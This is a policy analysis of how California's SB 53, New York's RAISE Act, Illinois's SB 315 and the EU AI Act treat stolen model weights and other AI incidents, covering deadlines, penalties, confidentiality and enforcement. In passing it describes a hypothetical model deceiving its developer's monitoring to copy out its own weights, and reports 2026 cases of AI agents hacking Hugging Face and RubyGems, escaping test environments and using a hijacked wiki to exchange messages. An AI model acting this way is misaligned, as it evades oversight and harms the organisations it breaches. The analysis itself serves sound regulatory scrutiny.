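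The draft was probably too broad. It applied only to developers that had trained at least one very large model, but it covered all their foundation models, whatever their size. Read literally, it required a report if an engineer at one of these developers opened the weights of a small, outdated model without permission. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, nevertheless described the list as "a tightly defined set of critical safety incidents".

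The committee added to the list at its July hearing. Under amendments that Wiener accepted, a developer would also have had to report when a model first reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Another amendment required developers to warn the authorities within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The committee did not change the wording on weights.

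### The amendments of 5 September

The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* traces the harm condition to amendments made on 5 September 2025. They added "that results in death or bodily injury" to the provision on weights and replaced "foundation model" with "frontier model". The second change alone was enough to resolve the case of the engineer and the outdated model.

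The same amendments narrowed the duty to report other kinds of incident. The July text would have required a developer to report a loss of control over a model that caused death, injury or damage to property, but the final text dropped damage to property. The July text also covered any model that used deception to get round the developer's controls outside a test, whereas the final text requires a report only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The amendments also removed the duty to report a new dangerous capability.

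Legislators therefore kept the rule that a model's deception is reportable when it creates a risk of harm, but made weight theft reportable only when it causes death or injury. Nobody involved seems to have explained the difference. If a model tricked its developer's monitoring software and copied out its own weights, the developer might have to report it within days, but if a criminal gang copied the same weights, the developer would not have to report it until someone had died or been injured.

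The condition also weakened the 24-hour warning rule, which applies only to critical safety incidents. If a developer learned that a gang had its weights and was about to use them in an attack, the July text would have required it to warn the authorities within a day. Under the AGORA text of the enacted law, the theft isn't a critical safety incident until it has injured someone, so this rule wouldn't require a warning before then, although other laws might.

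One other provision could cover a theft that injures nobody. Developers must report harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion of damage to property. If a stolen model, acting without human supervision, carried out a cyberattack that did this much damage, the developer might have to report it. But this provision also requires harm, and a fall in the developer's share price would not count because the law excludes lost equity value.

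The table sets the texts side by side.

| Text | What it covers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, passed August 2024, vetoed September 2024 | Theft, unauthorized access, accidental release or escape of weights, among others | The incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" |
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a foundation model's weights | None |
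| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | The same acts, for a frontier model's weights | "that results in death or bodily injury" |
| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Theft or escape of a model, among others | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" |
| RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | As in California | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | As in California | As in California |

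### Who asked for the harm condition

The clearest official explanation is one line in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The committee listed limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm" among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". It did not name the opponents who raised the concern.

Their published letters don't settle the matter. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the bill's definitions vague and contradictory, and asked Wiener to "eliminate vague triggers". Their main complaint about incident reporting was that a developer could not report what happened to its model after another company had modified it and was running it. This objection is reasonable, but it has little to do with a theft from the developer's own computers.

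The Chamber of Progress, another trade group, came closer when it complained that companies could face investigation over what a model might enable "rather than what it has demonstrably done". That principle would justify waiting for an injury before requiring a report, but the group was criticising the bill's treatment of catastrophic risk and of models that evade human control, and did not mention stolen weights.

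Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group. This does not show that Anthropic or TechNet wanted the harm condition. On 17 September Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. A spokesperson told the newspaper that his staff were "unable to answer" its questions about who had made the individual edits and why.

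The harm condition received very little scrutiny before the votes. In CalMatters' transcript of the 11 September hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener described the recent amendments, including the new revenue threshold and the $1 million maximum penalty. He did not mention the harm condition, and nobody asked about it. Adam Billen of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, testified that the final amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

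Senators had even less information. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), prepared for their final vote, does not mention the condition limiting which weight thefts must be reported. It reprints the Secure AI Project's praise for the "tightly defined set" of incidents, but the group was describing the July draft, which included every theft of weights.

The condition may have been a concession to the trade groups, but TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, and they still found its incident reporting too inflexible. Anthropic supported the bill. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic listed incident reporting among the bill's requirements but did not discuss which thefts companies would have to report.

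On this evidence, the condition could plausibly have come from the governor's office, the companies, or a drafter trying to narrow the whole list. The sponsors accepted it but may not have wanted it. They may well have considered it a minor concession to get Newsom to sign the bill after his veto the year before.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its condition for reporting a theft closely resembled the one in SB 1047. A theft was reportable if it happened in a way that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Bill Richling, a spokesperson for the bill's author, state senator Andrew Gounardes, told the San Francisco Public Press that this "could also include events that haven't yet led to harm".

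New York's approach at first looked stricter than California's. Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, said that autumn that New York had closed the loophole California had left open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act with the risk standard in December 2025, but in March 2026 she signed an amendment, S8828, that replaced the standard with California's wording. Illinois used the same wording in SB 315, which became law in July 2026.

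New York and Illinois took the wording of their harm condition from California's law, so the three laws are not independent support for it. The condition may therefore have come from a single round of private negotiations in Sacramento in late summer 2025.

### The case for waiting until someone is hurt

Since nobody has publicly defended the condition in detail, its case has to come from broader arguments about incident reporting.

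One argument for a narrow duty is that it produces fewer but more meaningful reports. Large developers have thousands of staff and constantly change who has access to what. If every unauthorized look at a set of weights were reportable, Cal OES could receive many reports of misconfigured permissions and overlook one of espionage. A report that explains how somebody reached the weights could also help the next thief. The trade groups warned in September that Cal OES would need strong protection against criminals and foreign adversaries for the risk summaries it was due to receive. Theft reports would need at least as much protection.

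These are good reasons to narrow the July draft, but legislators could have narrowed it less. They could have required reports only when someone had copied the weights, not merely accessed them, or they could have used New York's original wording. Successful thefts of frontier models are presumably rare, so requiring a report of each one would not overwhelm an agency.

Another argument is that an injury is a clearer trigger than a risk. Under SB 1047 or the first version of the RAISE Act, a developer whose weights had just been stolen would have had to judge how dangerous the theft was. It would have had an incentive to decide that the thief only wanted to use the model without paying. Whether someone has died or been injured is less open to interpretation, and a minor injury to one person is enough to trigger a report.

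But the developer must also know that the theft caused the injury, which may be much harder to establish than the theft itself. A developer can keep records of how customers use a model on its own computers, but it has none for a stolen copy running elsewhere. If a poisoner got advice from a stolen model, the police might never learn which model it was, and the developer might never learn of the poisoning. The July draft had the clearest trigger, because the developer only had to know that someone had accessed the weights without permission.

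Companies and legislators also have reason to want the same rules everywhere. A developer that has to classify one event under three definitions may get one wrong, and its lawyers will spend the first days after a theft comparing statutes. Anthropic wrote in its letter that it would prefer federal rules to "a patchwork of state regulations". OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law.

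The wish for uniformity can explain why New York and Illinois copied California, but not why California chose this condition. All three states could have agreed on New York's risk standard instead. Uniformity also makes a weak definition harder to fix, because any state that widened its own would no longer match the others.

California's definition could also affect federal rules. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state rule if the federal one is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Because the state rule has the harm condition, a federal rule with the same condition could qualify.

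### The case against

The main objection is that the authorities may learn of a theft too late to prevent the harm. Suppose a developer discovers on 10 January that criminals have copied its model's weights. The criminals sell the copy to a buyer, who retrains it to remove its safeguards and uses it in an attack that injures people on 1 September. The developer learns on 1 October that its model was involved.

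SB 1047 would have required the developer to report the theft by 13 January if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The July draft of SB 53 would have set the deadline at 25 January. The enacted law is most naturally read as starting the 15 days when the developer discovers the link to the injuries, so the report is due on 16 October, about nine months after the developer learned of the theft and six weeks after the attack.

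An earlier report would have let the authorities look for the thieves before the sale, warn likely targets, or tell other developers how the thieves got in. It might still not have stopped the buyer, because nobody can take back a copied file. Tsalidis argued that the theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities and the public, because it makes the entire model insecure.

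The condition also fits badly with SB 53's stated purpose. The legislature found that timely reports were essential to inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". In both July and September, the committee wrote that the reporting system was meant to ensure that people could deal with potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes", using the same sentence even though the definition had changed in between. In *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the Center for AI Safety likewise wrote that governments need to hear about incidents in time to intervene, but its example was "harms resulting from unauthorized access to model weights".

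One injury is far short of a catastrophe, so a report made after the first victim could still help prevent something much worse. That defence works best when the thief does limited harm at first, but it doesn't work for a biological weapon, because the first injuries might be the start of an epidemic.

The advice of Newsom's experts also weighed against the harm condition. They recommended incident reporting partly because comparable systems in other fields give governments information about equipment malfunctions, near misses and unforeseen hazards. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is close to being a near miss, but the harm condition excludes it. Billen told the committee that the final amendments brought the bill closer to the experts' recommendations. That may be true of the amendments as a whole, but it is hard to see how this change did so.

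The condition also makes the reports less useful for checking security claims, because whether a thief got past a developer's defences does not depend on what the thief did afterwards. A theft by a criminal group would count against Anthropic's ASL-3 claim as soon as it happened, but the state would be entitled to a report only if the group, or someone it sold the model to, later injured someone.

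A developer could also suffer a theft it had no duty to report and leave the description of its security on its website unchanged, even though SB 53 requires the largest developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. The law's ban on misleading statements might apply if the theft showed that the developer wasn't following its own procedures. But if the thief beat procedures that staff were following correctly, the description could remain accurate, and readers would have no way of knowing that the procedures had failed.

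## What a state incident report contains and who may read it

If a theft of model weights injures someone, California law requires the developer to report it to Cal OES. The report can be very short. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four items for the form: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

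A developer could fill in all four items without explaining how the thief got in, which controls failed or how long the intrusion lasted. Those facts would best test a security claim. Cal OES could add questions to its form, but SB 53 gives it no express power to demand logs or inspect a company's systems. A developer that learns more after reporting may amend its report but does not have to. First accounts can be badly wrong, as Google's first inquiry into Linwei Ding was.

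A company must file the report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses imminent danger, the company must also send a separate warning within 24 hours to whichever authority is appropriate, such as the police, so Cal OES may not be the first agency to learn of it.

Developers file reports through an online portal that is also open to the public. The Cal OES cybersecurity centre describes the portal on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

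### Who may read a report in California

The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist who requested one would probably not get it. Cal OES and the Attorney General may share them with other state and federal officials but are not required to. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's own cybersecurity. CalMatters reported that even legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed.

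The public will probably be able to read the anonymized summary that Cal OES must produce each year from January 2027, because the office posts such documents online under *Reports to the Legislature*. The summary may contain little, because only a handful of models exceeded the legal computing threshold in July 2026, according to the law firm Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). If Cal OES received only one report in a year, almost any detail about the stolen model could identify its developer, and the office might have to publish little more than the number of reports.

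### New York and Illinois

From 1 January 2027, developers will have to report the same kinds of incident in New York and Illinois, but faster and to different officials. In New York, reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, describes the department as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. It will have broad power to make rules, which Cal OES lacks, and might use that power to require the details that California's form leaves out.

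In Illinois, reports will go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; some duties from 2028 |
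| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if life is at imminent risk | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient of the normal report | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
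| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones | Up to $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

When the deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. Suppose a developer gets good evidence on 1 March 2027 that a poisoner used a stolen copy of its model, and confirms this on 20 March. Its report would be due by 4 March in New York and Illinois. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, so its report would be due on 4 April. The New York office may share reports with other government bodies, so Cal OES might hear about the poisoning from New York first.

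A report written within three days will usually contain less than one written within fifteen, but officials who receive it at least know to start asking questions.

Starting in 2028, New York will publish its own anonymized findings, again addressed to the governor and legislative leaders. A developer that followed an approved federal reporting rule instead of California's might not have to send California anything, but New York would require a copy of each federal report.

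### What a developer risks by not reporting

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is small for the companies concerned. It is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Yahoo paid the SEC $35 million for concealing its breach. The California bill originally set the maximum at $10 million, but legislators reduced it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

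The penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to report a critical safety incident, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

One concealed theft could involve several violations, for instance if the developer also made false statements about its security. The bad publicity might also cost more than any fine. But the fine alone would not do much to deter a developer that thought it could keep a fatal theft secret. Shareholder lawsuits, or an SEC case if the company was listed, would probably worry it more.

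### Comparing a report with a security claim

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. "Unreleased" most naturally means that the developer has not given out the weights, so the term would cover the weights of a model like Claude, which customers can use but not download.

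In November 2025 the advocacy group ARI objected that the law sets no standard for this protection, so a company could in effect write that it does almost nothing, and could drop a promise by publishing a new policy. That is true, but a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders could at least see that the promise had been dropped.

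SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, either. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that two people will approve every access to the weights, and says on its website that staff follow this rule. A contractor then copies the weights and sells them, and the buyer uses the model to injure someone. If an engineer had turned off the approval requirement months earlier, the developer violated its framework, whatever its executives believed. The website statement was also false, but the good-faith exception might cover it if the executives had relied on a careful internal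 check. The exception applies only to statements, so it would not excuse the framework violation.

Now suppose the rule was on and the contractor tricked a colleague into approving the access. The developer would have kept its promise and still lost the model, so the theft alone would not show that it had lied or broken the law. In both cases, the developer could report that a contractor had copied the weights without permission, and an official would have to ask for more details before comparing the incident with the claim.

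### Which officials could make the comparison

In California, Cal OES reads the report, but only the Attorney General can sue. Cal OES does not have to forward the report or compare it with the developer's framework. The Attorney General could therefore miss a violation that was fairly obvious from a report Cal OES holds. Illinois avoids this by sending every report to its Attorney General as well.

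The Attorney General can subpoena a developer without waiting for Cal OES, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* shows. A subpoena might also produce the unredacted framework and logs showing whether staff followed it.

Federal officials could make a broader comparison because the FTC's authority covers deceptive claims in general, not only those about frameworks or catastrophic risk. According to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, the FTC could act against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. But the FTC missed Uber's second breach while investigating the first, so someone would probably need to send it the report.

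Whether any of these offices would do the work depends partly on staff. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the expert report behind SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and their resources. Cal OES has recruited at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a law that trusts companies to disclose their practices and empowers government to verify them. According to the paper, California still has to decide how to sort and prioritise information about incidents.

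Members of the public can read a developer's framework, apart from its redactions, but not the incident reports they would also need to check the developer's security claims. They can't sue a developer to get the facts either because, according to Crowell, none of the three laws allows private lawsuits over these duties.

The Illinois audits could help more. The law requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and if the developer has not substantially complied with the law, the auditor must explain each deviation. An auditor could expose a broken promise about the weights even if nobody had stolen them. The two law firms differ on how much outsiders would see. Levi and colleagues say that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report with a summary and send it to state officials, while Crowell says that it must publish a high-level summary and give officials the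 report on request. Under either reading, a developer could pass the audit by complying fully with a weak framework.

### Employees as a second source

Employees can tell officials about thefts that their company has no duty to report. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

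This part of the law uses a broader definition of a critical safety incident, which also includes weight theft that causes damage to or loss of property. The broader definition does not widen the company's duty to report, but it makes it easier for staff who guard the weights to qualify as covered employees. Suppose criminals copied a model because the company had ignored its own two-person rule, and nobody had yet come to harm. The company would not have to report the theft to Cal OES, but a security engineer could tell the Attorney General that the company had violated its framework. The engineer's account might be much more useful for checking a security claim than the company's four-item form.

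Many other people who might know about a theft have less protection. Legislators removed contractors from this part of the bill, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. Employees in other jobs can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. Illinois will extend protection to contractors, according to Crowell.

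Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for complaints, with monthly updates on any investigation. They must share the complaints with officers and directors at least every quarter, but not with any officer or director the complaint accuses. OpenAI officially warned Leopold Aschenbrenner after he took his security memo to board members. Today a covered employee could get such a memo to the board through this channel if it alleged a danger or violation covered by the law.

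A covered employee who sues a company over punishment must show that the protected report probably contributed to it. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. These rules favour the employee, but they may not be enough to persuade someone to risk a career in a small industry. Employees' reports are exempt from the public-records law. From 2027 the Attorney General will produce an anonymised summary of them each year.

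### Reports received so far

Cal OES has not published a count of the reports it has received in the law's first eleven months. The only official statement about a particular case seems to concern the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

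In September, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, said the public had learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that AI agents had breached. It did not list mandatory reports as a source. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, but did not say whether developers had reported any of them under SB 53.

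Cal OES may have received several reports or none. Its first yearly summary should settle the number.

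## Serious-incident duties in the European Union

OpenAI reported the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to the European Union's AI Office, even though California officials said the attack did not meet their state's threshold. The AI Office is the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", but its definition leaves out most thefts of model weights. However, a voluntary code that most leading Western developers have signed gives them five days to report a theft of weights and does not mention injury.

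### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(49) of the Act, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
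- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is broader than the harm condition in the American state laws, because damage to property can be enough. But it still depends on the incident's consequences. If criminals had copied a developer's weights but not yet used them, the theft would not clearly have led to any of the four outcomes.

A regulator could try to fit such a theft into the definition. The weights are valuable property, although the developer still has them after a thief copies them. If the model had memorised personal data, the theft might involve a violation of the GDPR and therefore of fundamental rights. The term "AI system" is a further obstacle because it means a working product such as ChatGPT, not the model inside it. Copying a file from a storage server would be hard to call a malfunction of ChatGPT. DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition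 vague or undefined, and that industry has criticised this.

### Articles 55 and 73

Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), the Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. The Commission can also designate other models. As quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the article requires developers to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. It does not set a deadline in days.

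Article 55 also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, while SB 53 sets no security standard. "Adequate" is vague, but the requirement gives the AI Office grounds to investigate a theft even if the developer had no duty to report it.

Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Those reports go to national market surveillance authorities (Latham & Watkins, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, 2025). Article 73 uses the same definition of a serious incident but concerns harm from products in use, so it would rarely cover stolen weights. The draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) issued that September covers reports under Article 73, not Article 55.

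The European Commission had expected Article 73 reporting to begin in August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

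### The five-day deadline for stolen weights

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice to help developers comply with the Act. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets a deadline for the first report on each type of incident.

| What the involvement of the developer's model led to | Deadline for the initial report |
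|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

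The entry on breaches contains no condition about injury. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as access to weights or their transfer from secure storage, whether by the model itself or by an "unauthorised actor", which includes a human thief. Taken on its own, Commitment 9 therefore makes a theft of weights reportable even if nobody has been hurt.

The other three deadlines closely follow Article 73, which also allows two, ten or fifteen days. The five-day class has no counterpart there or in Article 3(49), so the drafters seem to have added it deliberately.

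The deadline applies if the "involvement" of the developer's model led to the breach. That wording fits a model that breaks into another company's servers better than one that somebody steals. But the drafters would have had little reason to mention unauthorised actors if they had meant to exclude ordinary theft.

### What goes into the reports

The initial report must cover seven things: the dates of the incident, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any steps it recommends to the authorities. The chain of events should include how a thief got in, a detail that California's four-item form does not specifically require. If the developer does not yet know something, it must record that in the report.

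Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an updated report at least every four weeks. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds a root cause analysis and any patterns found through monitoring, such as data on near misses. To resolve a theft, the developer must correct the harm if it can, and assess and mitigate the remaining risks. It does not have to recover the stolen copy, which may be impossible. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

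If a signatory discovered on 10 January 2027 that criminals had copied its model's weights, its initial report would be due by 15 January, and updates by 12 February and 12 March. If it resolved the incident on 31 March, the final report would be due by 30 May.

The root cause analysis mainly covers the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them. A stolen model may not have produced any outputs yet, so a developer would have to rely on the part about failures or circumventions of its protections, which matters most for testing a security claim.

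The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal suggests the template should have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal says it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

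### Whether the Act overrides the Code

The Code's glossary says that the Act's definition prevails wherever the chapter uses a term defined in Article 3, and "serious incident" is one of those terms. A developer could therefore argue that Commitment 9 sets deadlines only for events that meet the Act's definition. On that reading, it would have five days to report a theft that had caused serious damage to property, for example, but would not have to report one that had caused no harm.

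However, the other three deadlines already cover every outcome in the Act's definition, so on the narrow reading the entry on breaches would only shorten the deadline for some of those outcomes. Under the Code, signatories should also interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and it is hard to assess the risk from a stolen model without knowing about the theft.

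The narrow reading is probably stronger legally, because a voluntary code cannot expand a statute and this code expressly defers to the statute. But the broad reading better reflects what the drafters wanted. A cautious signatory would report the theft, though the narrow reading gives signatories a respectable argument for not doing so.

A developer that took the narrow view might still have to tell the AI Office about a theft by updating its Model Report. Signatories must send the office this report before releasing a model, and it must justify why the risks are acceptable. They must update it if something materially undermines that justification, and the Code gives near misses as an example. A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, which fairly describes a theft that has not yet hurt anyone.

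The developer must complete such an update within a "reasonable" amount of time and then share it within five business days. The AI Office might therefore learn of the theft weeks later than under the five-day rule, but it would not have to wait for an injury.

### Who signed, and what binds the others

By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, as had smaller developers including Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

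Companies that did not sign the Code of Practice must still comply with Article 55, but they may use other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta, which did not sign, would have to report a serious incident without undue delay, but it has not accepted the Code's five-day deadline or its list of what a report must contain. If somebody stole Meta's unreleased weights and nobody came to harm, Meta could argue that the theft was not a "serious incident" as the Act defines it.

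The Code is a way for signatories to show that they comply, but it does not bind them as a statute would. If a signatory ignored the five-day deadline, the AI Office would probably have to show a violation of Article 55 itself before imposing a fine.

### Powers and confidentiality

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), it may request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it may ask for a model to be restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and developers can also be fined for supplying incomplete information (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million,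 far above the penalties in the American state laws.

The office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers if those fail. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a whistleblower channel, through which it could learn of a theft that a company chose not to report.

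The Commission may not have enough staff to use all this well. The Next Web counted 36 people in the enforcement unit in July 2026. A year earlier, the experts who led drafting of the Code's safety chapter had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

Article 78 requires the Commission and national authorities to keep the information they receive, including trade secrets, confidential. They may share it with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it. The Code confirms that this article covers everything signatories send to the AI Office, so the public has no general right to read an incident report.

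### Comparing an incident with the security a developer described

For a signatory, the AI Office could make this comparison better than any American state agency. Signatories must set a Security Goal, in which they specify the attackers their defences should stop. In the Model Report, they must describe this goal, all the security measures in place, and how those measures meet it. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, unless national security law requires cuts.

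The goal must cover outside attackers other than states. The Code defines their capability as roughly that of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start without access to the company. This standard is much easier to test than Anthropic's public claim that its models are "highly protected".

The goal must also cover insiders, including senior researchers, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and AI models. Anthropic's ASL-3 claim excludes sophisticated insiders, but because Anthropic signed the Code, it apparently has to tell the AI Office how it protects its weights against insiders too. If a sophisticated insider stole the weights, the theft might not contradict Anthropic's public claim but could contradict what it had told the AI Office.

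Suppose a contractor copies a model's weights to a private laptop, and the developer finds out six weeks later. The Code expects signatories to have alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. An official could see from the dates and chain of events in the initial report that no alert had stopped the contractor. The official could then look up the alert in the Model Report and ask whether it had failed or staff had ignored it, as Google's staff overlooked Linwei Ding's uploads.

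The comparison might still take months, because the initial report does not have to list the controls that failed and the final report is not due until 60 days after the incident is resolved. If the developer had not signed the Code, the AI Office might have no Model Report to consult and would have to request the information. The Code also exempts a model from the security commitments if anybody can download a more capable one.

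Members of the public could not do the same, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details.

### Reports and inquiries so far

The Commission has been more forthcoming about individual cases than Cal OES. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 18 September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, a software registry. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May. OpenAI said the agents had performed harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

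Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty narrowly, because it did report the more serious attack on Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have believed that nothing serious had happened at RubyGems. OpenAI's report of the Hugging Face attack is weak evidence that a signatory will report a cybersecurity breach that injured nobody, because the attack was already public or about to be.

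The accounts conflict over a third incident, in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Euractiv says the company did not report the incident. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, says Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that it did. Both articles refer to the Commission's warning that incident reports are "not just a tick-box", so one outlet may have misunderstood which incident the Commission meant. Euractiv's information may also have been out of date because OpenAI had since filed a report.

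Regnier would not say when OpenAI had sent the report. The agents used the wiki in the spring and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, so the report's date would help show whether OpenAI had reported "without undue delay". Outsiders can therefore learn from a spokesperson that a report exists without being able to tell whether it was on time.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies but said that the office's requests covered security,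 outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

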